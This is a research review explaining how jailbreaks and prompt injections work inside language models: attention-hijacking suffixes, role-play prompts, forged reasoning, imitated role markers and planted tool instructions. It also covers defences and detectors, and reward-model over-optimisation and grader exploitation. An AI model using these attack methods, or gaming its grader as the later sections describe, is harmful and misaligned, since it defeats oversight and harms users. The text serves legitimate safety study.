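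The safety heads did different jobs in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Deng and colleagues used the reversed question from Zhao and colleagues' work to test whether each model still recognised harmful requests. In Llama-2, setting the safety heads to zero cut the recognition rate from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads help detect harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate stayed at 97.1% when the heads were set to zero. Amplifying them fivefold reduced it to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused so strongly that it answered the reversed question wrongly. The heads in Qwen2.5 seem to carry out the refusal after something else has detected the harm.

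### Suffixes that capture attention

Some jailbreaks end a request with a string of apparent nonsense that a program has optimised. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how these suffixes work in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They built 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. They checked their main findings on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B.

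Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, so the researchers could block one route at a time. When they stopped the fixed tokens before the answer from receiving information from the suffix, the jailbreaks almost always failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix had far less effect. They then took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instruction and copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most pairs, this alone made the failed attack work.

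Qi and colleagues found that the opening of the answer matters, but the suffixes also do more than produce an agreeable first word. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the answer with agreement themselves, blocking the route to the fixed tokens still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

To measure how much of the information at the last fixed token came from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated

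dominance = (s · y) / ‖y‖²

Here y is everything that attention adds at that token in one layer, and s is the part that comes from the suffix. The shares of all earlier tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, the optimised suffixes contributed on average more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including jailbreaks written by people. In some layers, nearly all of y came from the suffix and almost none from the harmful instruction.

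Suffixes that worked on more instructions also had greater dominance. This is a correlation, but blocking and copying attention directly changed the outcome. Together, these results indicate fairly clearly that in this type of attack, the harmful request is still in the prompt but little information from it reaches the position where the answer begins.

### What changes under role-play

Role-play jailbreaks use ordinary language and state the harmful request openly. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, August 2026) tested four such prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Across the models and two collections of requests, refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

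For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones gave a harm signal. They measured it with and without role-play, and calculated how much of the original signal was left:

share left = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

Here r is the signal without role-play and δ is the signal with it. The share is 1 if the signal has not changed, and 0 if it has disappeared or now points in an unrelated direction.

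In the late layers of three of the four models, when role-play overcame a refusal, 75% to 80% of the usual signal remained at the request itself, but only 9% to 14% remained at the tokens where the answer begins. Even when the model still refused, role-play reduced the signal at the start of the answer to 26% to 30% of its usual level.

In every model except Gemma, the comparison also removed a standard opening instruction, which could explain some of the change. Gemma showed the same pattern without that difference, so role-play alone can produce it.

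Chowdhury and colleagues also split each prompt into a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer, and tested every combination. The parts strengthened each other. Without a persona, adding the instructions to the scenario raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

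They then replaced the outputs of particular components with the outputs from a prompt that lacked one part. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the outputs of three heads in layer 15 with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). The answer instructions worked through other components. When the outputs came from a prompt without those instructions, the most effective replacement was in the part of layer 10 that processes each token separately, and it cut compliance by 33.3 points. Replacing random groups of heads didn't have comparable effects.

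The reverse replacements had a much weaker effect. Putting the scenario heads' outputs into a prompt without a scenario raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads matter to the attack but don't reproduce all of it. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads respond to the difference between acting out a situation and analysing it, but the effects changed with the exact wording and didn't confirm this.

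### Suppressed signals or different pathways?

Most of this evidence suggests that jailbreaks suppress the signals behind refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported that optimised suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and role-play has a similar effect at the start of the answer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that different attacks suppress different signals.

Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. Attacks that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both signals. Attacks that reworded the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. The researchers count this last case as suppression too, since one of the two signals was missing, but it shows that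 an active refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

The harmfulness signal came back while the model wrote its harmful answer, strongly for attacks that used personas or rewording and more weakly for those that used code. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm in what it is writing, but too late to change its answer, which resembles Anthropic's case. However, they measured each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which made them more likely to find a signal. The signal could also reflect the topic of the text more than any judgement about it.

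*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that jailbreaks route around safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. The researchers traced influences between internal features in Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared an attack with a harmless prompt. An attack's success correlated with how much the strongest pathways changed (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), but not significantly with the number of suppressed features (r = −0.127, p = 0.503).

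That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence, because the study had only 30 pairs of prompts and four successful attacks. The confidence interval for the first correlation runs from 0.189 to 0.722, and a different outcome for one or two attacks could have changed the correlation considerably. The count of suppressed features was zero in 23 of the 30 pairs, which left little variation from which to estimate a correlation.

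The comparison also uses the wrong baseline for testing suppression. A harmless cooking question gives a model no reason to refuse, so its refusal features should already be inactive, leaving nothing for an attack to suppress. The other studies compared an attack with the plain version of the same harmful request, which does activate refusal. Wagle and colleagues also built their graphs from early layers only, whereas Deng and colleagues found important heads in the middle and late layers.

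Further tests didn't strengthen the case. On 500 more pairs, the pathway measure was zero every time, because the prompts in each pair were so different that their graphs had no matching paths. Wagle and colleagues also removed the three features that had grown most in each successful attack, but all four attacks still worked. They take this as a sign that the attacks work through many features at once, but it could equally mean that they picked the wrong features.

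The two ideas are compatible, because optimised suffixes change where the final tokens get their information, and this kind of rerouting weakens the signal from the harmful request. On present evidence, suppression at the start of the answer explains suffix and role-play attacks well, but rewording attacks less well.

### Repairs and needless refusals

Strengthening a signal that jailbreaks weaken can increase refusal of harmful requests, but it can also increase refusal of harmless ones. Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average for prompts without the scenario. When the prompt had no persona, this raised refusal of harmful requests by 59.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.6 in Gemma 2. It also raised refusal of their harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so Gemma refused at least 87.4% of harmless requests,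 too many for it to be of much use.

Other repairs target narrower parts of the mechanism. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the influence of suffixes on the final tokens, which at least halved the success of suffix attacks with little loss of general ability. This should help only against attacks that rely on that influence.

Deng and colleagues used the competition between heads. At each step they ran the model normally, once with its safety heads amplified and once with its continuation heads amplified, and combined the three sets of scores for the next token:

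z = z(normal) + α [z(safety) − z(continuation)]

Running the model three times is slow, so a copy was also trained to imitate the combined output. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including its score on an instruction-following test.

| Version | Jailbreak success, JailbreakBench | Jailbreak success, MaliciousInstruct | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
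| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 18.0% | 11.0% | 59.2% |
| Steering with random heads | 30.0% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| Steering with the chosen heads | 9.0% | 7.0% | 61.6% |
| Copy trained on the steered output | 8.0% | 5.0% | 71.9% |

The random heads had little effect on jailbreaks, so the choice of heads mattered. Steering made the model worse at following instructions, but the trained copy recovered almost all of that loss. The comparison doesn't measure how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests, and it covers only the type of jailbreak that Deng and colleagues used to find the heads.

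Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link between harm and refusal. They trained the model so that both signals would be active on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the training penalty was

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

where each p measures how closely the activations align with one of the two directions, and m is the level that training aims for. For a harmless request, the penalty was instead max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refusal)). They applied the same penalties while the model was writing its answer, because some attacks hide the harm until then. They also trained it to refuse harmful requests explicitly and to keep its usual answers to harmless ones.

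Averaged over four attacks, the success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The repaired models also refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. This is the most encouraging of these results because it suggests that making refusal harder to bypass doesn't have to increase needless refusals. Because the training combined several penalties, the overall improvement doesn't show how much the link itself contributed.

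Targeting smaller components can still have side effects. *NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes neurons that mainly support safety from those that also support a model's general abilities, because changing the second kind can make the model less useful.

Zhao and colleagues used the model's harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests, without changing its answers. Across several jailbreak methods, this detector worked as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, and it kept working after attackers had retrained the main model to comply. It can also reduce needless refusals, because a model sometimes refuses a request that its harmfulness signal marks as harmless. But a detector that reads only the request would probably miss attacks disguised as code, where Chua and colleagues found little sign of harm before the model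 began to answer.

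## Why language models mistake planted text for instructions

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against many prompt injections, because the planted request is often one the model should carry out if its user made it. An email assistant, for example, should forward messages when its user asks, but not because an email it is reading contains that request. It therefore has to track who wrote each piece of text. Current models do this unreliably, partly because they infer the source of a text from its style and layout.

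### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. This sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier answers and reasoning, and the output of tools such as a web browser. Software adds role tags, which label each part as "system", "user", "tool" and so on, and special tokens that mark where each message starts and ends. An outsider can't insert special tokens, because if a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens.

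The tags get their meaning from training. Developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and tool output has no authority to give orders. Nothing in the architecture enforces this ranking. As Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, point out, a standard model starts with the same list of numbers, or embedding, for a word whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. The same layers then process both, and the model has to work out the difference from context. (Database injection exploits a similar mixing of commands and data.)

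According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), a model can reliably identify the role of a piece of text by finding the latest genuine special token before it and reading the role name next to that token, which a two-layer transformer can do. But in ordinary training data, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so less reliable methods, such as judging by style, give the right answer almost as often. Training therefore does little to favour the reliable method.

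### Probes that learn only the effect of a tag

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model internally assigns to each token. They trained a classifier on 250 passages of web text, each placed in five kinds of tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They controlled for position in the sequence, so only the tags distinguished the five versions. Real conversations were unsuitable as training data because user messages differ from tool output in style as well as in their tags.

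A linear probe then learned to predict the role from a token's activations h:

P(role | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are learned weights, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token's "user score" is the probability the probe assigns to the user role.

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with the open model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, its user score was only 2%.

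The probe had learned only how tags change the activations, so its response to untagged text suggests that writing style changes them in a similar way. Any later layer that relies on this signal would mistake a good imitation of a role's style for text inside that role's tags. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

The same pattern appeared in 200 conversations with each of four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Users' messages placed inside tool tags still had user scores of 76% to 88% and tool scores below 20%.

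Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representations. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the model could also record the genuine tag in a direction the probe doesn't read. Edelman and colleagues found the original probes inconsistent and got better results by training probes on sequences of several messages instead of single messages.

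### Role confusion and attack success

To test whether role confusion matters for attacks, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests sent to six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5). On 313 requests, the attack success rate rose from 0–4% to 17–52% for the GPT-5 models and to more than 80% for the others. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the attack probably doesn't work by persuasion.

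Another language model then rewrote the forged reasoning in a more ordinary style while keeping the argument, and the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This intervention is good evidence that style affects whether the attack works. In gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure cut success to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42%.

It is less certain that the change in style works through role confusion. Rewriting the text lowered the average reasoning score from 79% to 29%, but it could also have changed other things, such as how official the text sounded.

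The probe evidence is correlational. Across 626 original and rewritten attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. Some of this increase reflects the difference between the original and rewritten texts.

A second test used a more typical prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers computed the scores before the model had written any of its response to the page.

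Framings that name the user might work better for some other reason, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a regression that took the claimed role into account:

log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × (user score) + (adjustment for the claimed role)

A user score 0.1 higher therefore goes with about e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times the odds of success, even among framings that claim the same role. A framing could still affect both the score and the outcome through something the regression didn't measure.

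A more direct test would change the internal role signal and leave the text alone. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did something close to this. They wrote prompts in which the user either asked the model to carry out a command or asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B could tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

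Yet when Yu and colleagues weakened this signal during prompt injections in a simulated workplace chat, attack success stayed near its usual 34.6%. Intervening on a different direction, estimated by comparing successful and failed attacks, cut the rate to 21.2%. A model can therefore represent the difference between an instruction and quoted text without that signal controlling what it does. This result doesn't refute Ye and colleagues' account, because the signal came from the wording of the user's request, not from role tags.

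### Imitating the layout

Cues other than style also mislead models. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. In one version, a message contained text that sounded like several speakers. In another, imitation message markers surrounded random text. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the first version, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong on it but failed on the second.

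Attacks that combined both cues were very effective. Edelman and colleagues measured how often a model carried out malicious tasks when the user requested them and when the same requests were planted in tool output. Comparing the two rates separates confusion about the source of a request from willingness to do the task.

| Model | Request from the user | Planted request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
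| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Three of these models followed planted requests about as often as real ones. However, the attacker in this test could insert any text into the tool's output, whereas some real tools would filter or alter it.

### Attention drawn away from the instruction

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) explains prompt injection by where a model's attention goes. Just before a model starts its answer, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. With ordinary data, certain heads give much of this weight to the original instruction. When the data contains a planted instruction, these heads shift weight from the original instruction to the planted one, which the paper calls the distraction effect.

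To find the heads involved, they compared random sentences with and without a simple planted command. They kept a head if

μ(ordinary) − 4σ(ordinary) > μ(attacked) + 4σ(attacked)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the weight on the original instruction. The average weight across these heads is the focus score, and a low score suggests an attack.

More successful types of attack left less attention on the original instruction. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports a similar shift as attacks get stronger. But a model has to read a planted instruction to follow it, so the shift could be part of following the instruction rather than the reason the model follows it.

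*IterInject* (2026) took 28 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-27B and blocked the model's attention to the planted text. Blocking it in layers 31 to 47 stopped 32% of the attacks, compared with 14% for early layers and 11% for late ones. Attention in those middle-to-late layers seems to help the attacks succeed, but the differences amount to only five or six attacks, and most attacks still worked with those layers blocked.

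The amount of attention doesn't fully explain whether a model follows planted instructions. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of automatic grading, compared three warnings against such instructions. All three reduced attention to the planted text, but some protected the grader much better than others, and more attention to a warning didn't reliably mean better protection. The warning's position and wording also seemed to matter.

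The attention and role accounts are compatible. Attention heads might attend to planted text because the model represents it similarly to a user's message. These experiments don't establish whether the attention or the resemblance comes first.

### Repeating an earlier tool call

A model may also call a tool for an attacker because it has just called one for the user. Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* traced a partly successful attack on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The strongest influences came from an earlier, legitimate tool call, which the model seemed to be repeating. Changing features at the planted text gave mixed results, and larger changes made the output unintelligible.

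Repetition alone can't explain why one attack works and another fails, because all 544 prompts in the test had the same structure, including the earlier tool call. The attacks' success also depended on the format. The first version put the tool's result inside the assistant's own message. Moving it to a separate tool role greatly reduced average success for every tool, as the role account would predict. When the researchers also used the model's standard format for describing tools, average success was 7.5%. They warn that their traces were incomplete and that the findings may not apply to other models.

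### Training models to ignore planted instructions

If models haven't learned which text has authority, further training might teach them. *TopicAttack* (2025) tests two defences that use such training on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in a designated part of the prompt, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers to the original instruction over answers to a planted one. The simplest attack succeeded 54% to 71% of the time without a defence, 0.1% to 12.8% with StruQ, and 0.1% to 2.8% with SecAlign.

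These are large improvements, but a model can resist a familiar attack without tracking roles correctly. Ye and colleagues cite tests of late-2025 models in which people who kept adapting their attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, even though the models had almost perfect benchmark scores. They write that newer models have improved only somewhat. Most leading closed models now resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to distrust text that resembles their own reasoning. The researchers worry that this distrust could weaken the link between a model's genuine reasoning and its actions.

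Edelman and colleagues found that training a model against misleading content hardly helps it against imitation markers, and vice versa. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on each kind of imitation, and each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The copy trained on markers got no better at handling misleading content, while the copy trained on misleading content reached at most 36.2% accuracy on a few kinds of marker.

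A two-layer toy model suggests why. At first it identified the speaker from nearby words. After training on examples where those words were misleading, it relied on speaker markers instead. But it didn't distinguish genuine markers from imitations, so it became vulnerable to imitation markers, which it had previously resisted.

### Marking data in the embeddings

Zverev and colleagues changed the architecture so that every token shows whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Their method, ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instructions alone. For data, it splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

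(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The rotated pair is at right angles to the original, because x₁(−x₂) + x₂x₁ = 0, so the same word has clearly different embeddings in the two roles. The rotation adds no weights for the model to learn. Software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't undo it by imitating a message marker.

Zverev and colleagues trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. The comparison models received prompts with special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was instructions and which was data. The table gives average attack success on two collections of prompt injections.

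| Test | Comparison models | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

An earlier design, ISE, adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data, but it reduced attack success by no more than about two points on any of these tests. A distinct mark is evidently not enough, because the model's later layers must also use it. ASIDE's remaining failures suggest that its models still use the mark imperfectly. The tests covered only single exchanges with two roles, which are much simpler than an agent's work.

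### Monitoring attention and roles

Both accounts also suggest ways to detect an attack from a model's activations. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared several detectors on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The table shows how well three of the detectors separated attacks from harmless prompts, measured by AUROC.

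| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield, trained to spot injections | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention and role scores are better at finding successful attacks, while PIShield is better at finding failed ones. This may be because a blatant injection is easy for a model both to recognise and to reject. The comparison doesn't show whether attention or role confusion matters more, because Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probe to measure resemblance to a system prompt instead of a user's message.

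Edelman and colleagues made role probes into a more effective detector. The software that runs a model tracks the true source of every message, so it can raise an alarm when the probe assigns part of a tool's output to the user. Their probes, trained on conversations made of random tokens, separated clean from attacked inputs almost perfectly. These probes also outperformed probes trained on realistic injections when false alarms were limited to 1%.

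Asking the model who sent each passage was much less secure. When an attacker planted a false answer along with the command, Gemma 4 31B missed nearly every attack. The role probes still caught these attacks, but they can't detect an injection that succeeds without imitating another role.

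## When one part of a system exploits errors in another

A system can exploit its own weaknesses without an outside attacker. This can happen whenever one part produces many plans or answers and another part, the grader, scores them so the system can keep the best. Every grader makes mistakes, and a plan is more likely to be chosen if the grader overrates it. Searching for high scores therefore also means searching for the grader's errors, much as attacking an image classifier means searching for the classifier's errors.

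There is good evidence that one model can exploit errors in another, as when a language model exploits errors in the model that grades it during training. It is much less clear whether one part of a trained network exploits errors in another part.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose a system's grader scores a set of equally good plans, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The scores are right on average, but the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the grader overrates the top-scoring plan by about 1.54s when there are 10 plans, 2.51s when there are 100 and 3.24s when there are 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) connects this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of a chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates were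 unbiased before the choice.

Plans usually differ in quality, so selection also finds better plans. If true quality is normally distributed too, with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², then a plan with the score x has an average true quality of

x · σ² / (σ² + s²)

With σ = s = 1, the true quality of a plan that scores above average is, on average, half its score. The best of 10 plans has an average score of 2.18 and an average true quality of 1.09, while the best of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average true quality of 2.29. Searching more plans therefore makes the score overestimate quality by more, but still finds a better plan on average.

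### How more search can lead to worse plans

More search can lead to worse choices if the grader greatly overrates a few plans. Suppose, in the same example, one plan in 10,000 scores 10 although its true quality is −10. Ordinary plans almost never score that high, so the system will choose one of these bad plans whenever its search includes one.

| Plans searched | Chance of including a plan that fools the grader | Average true quality of the chosen plan |
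|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | −5.32 |

Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, since a test on 300 random plans has only a 3% chance of including one that fools the grader.

Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people try to raise it. Demski and Garrabrant describe four forms. Regressional Goodhart is the disappointment that comes from random errors. In extremal Goodhart, a search reaches unusual cases where the score no longer tracks quality, as in the table. Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the score doesn't raise quality because the two were only correlated, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, an intelligent agent manipulates the score.

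A system that plans with a learned model of the world predicts the result of each sequence of actions and picks the one with the best prediction, so an overly favourable prediction works like a grader's error. The number of sequences grows very quickly with their length. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are almost 10 million. If the errors were independent, the planner would overrate its choice by about 5.3s. Similar plans tend to share errors, which lowers that figure, but a wide search can also reach situations unlike anything in the model's training data, where the model's errors may be much larger. A planner that takes one step, observes the result and plans again can correct some of these errors before they do much harm.

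Another remedy is to discount high scores. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which true quality has a variance of 1 and every score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A plan that scores 9 must then have a quality of −1 or 19, and 19 is so unlikely that the quality is almost certainly −1. Discounting works only if the grader's designer knows how the errors are distributed. In the table's example, the discount for normal errors would halve every score, and the plans that fool the grader would still rank highest, with a score of 5.

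A quantilizer instead limits the search by picking a plan at random from the top fraction f of a trusted collection. If the grader overrates plans in the whole collection by at most c on average, it overrates the chosen plan by at most c/f on average, even if all the errors are at the top. In the example, plans that fool the grader make up 0.01% of the collection, so they can make up at most 1% of the top 1%. But it's hard to know which collection to trust or how small to make f. Demski and Garrabrant caution that a smaller f will seem to improve results until the system fails, possibly without warning.

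### Parts that work at cross purposes

Demski and Garrabrant treat these errors as part of a broader problem they call subsystem alignment, which is how to keep an agent's parts from working against one another. They imagine an agent in which one subsystem forms beliefs and another acts, using those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the one that forms beliefs, its easiest way to seem successful may be to make the beliefs falsely optimistic.

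A design is robust to relative scale if it still works when some of its parts are much more capable than others. Generative adversarial networks often lack this robustness. One network produces images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both learn by competing. If one becomes far better than the other, the training signal is no longer useful and training can fail.

Designers may still need parts with different goals because large tasks have to be divided. An agent that builds houses might need a part that works only on stairs, but that part shouldn't improve the stairs at the expense of the house. Giving every part the whole goal would defeat the purpose of dividing the task, but a part with a narrower goal may do better by making the rest of the system register success than by succeeding. Parts with different goals can also arise without designers choosing them, because a search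 for a good program may find one that is itself optimising for something else.

The same argument had appeared in a blog post, *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a part can pursue its goal within limits, such as a fixed amount of time or a small set of actions. For example, he aims to write good posts without rechecking every word. nostalgebraist added that engineers already handle imperfect goals by limiting what a model's output can affect, so a model that only chooses which items to show a user could do little harm even if it were far more intelligent than a person. David Manheim replied that a part can't fully serve a goal that nobody has fully given it, however intelligent or simple the part is.

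Demski and Garrabrant accept that treating subsystems as agents with their own goals isn't very realistic. In the comments, Garrabrant also wrote that a system is more likely to go wrong in some random direction than through a part that competently pursues the goal its programmers gave it. This makes a struggle between scheming subsystems less plausible, but selecting for high scores can exploit a grader's errors without such a struggle. A program that generates plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score has no goals, yet it would still find plans that the grader overrates.

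### Which designs encourage exploitation

An agent can use a grader to compare a few plans, or it can have high scores as its only goal. In the second design, a plan that fools the grader achieves the agent's goal. A better grader makes such plans harder to find but doesn't remove the incentive to look for them, and a more capable agent will be better at finding them. This is a reason to train agents to pursue the intended result itself. An agent that cared about clean rivers, for example, would have no reason to look for plans that trick its own judgement of what is clean.

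However, this change of design may only replace the conflict within the agent with a less visible one between the agent and its developers. The developers still have to train the agent to care about clean rivers, and its idea of a clean river may differ from theirs. It might then find a plan that fits its own idea perfectly but that the developers would see as an exploit. The two designs may still differ in risk. An agent that compares three familiar plans selects much less strongly for errors than one that searches through millions, so the risk depends on how many plans the agent considers and where they come from.

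*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares training and testing methods in which a helper model guides or checks a main model. It gives subjective ratings of the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned model of people's preferences | Medium | High | High |
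| Using AI systems to help people judge answers | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly imitating copies of the model that work together | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to exploit a helper is strong when the model is trained to raise the helper's score, because training then rewards the exploit. The incentive is weaker with an auditing tool, which doesn't supply a training signal. Some incentive remains because developers may stop a run or change its settings when an audit goes badly, which gradually selects for models that pass.

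FAR.AI assumes that helpers will have errors to exploit, and its strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays better than any human. The training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. More search made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions. The attacker was a separate program trained for the purpose, so the result shows that very capable models can have exploitable errors, but not that a system will exploit its own helper.

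### Over-optimised reward models

Reward models provide more direct evidence. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot's weights so that it more often gives answers the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against a reward model goes too far. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score rose at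 first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when n is 1,000. The gold score R, counted from its starting value, closely followed these curves:

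best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later loss. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results for n up to 60,000.

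Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, even in answers that are already far too long. Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors true quality keeps rising with the score. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores remained reliable under more optimisation.

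A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. This counts against the simplest form of the worry about relative scale, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate its grader deliberately.

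Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements should help. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and retrain between them, and if α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The last term, βd ln k, is the gain from retraining. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but didn't test it.

Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model, since a model can also go wrong by fitting limited preference data too closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

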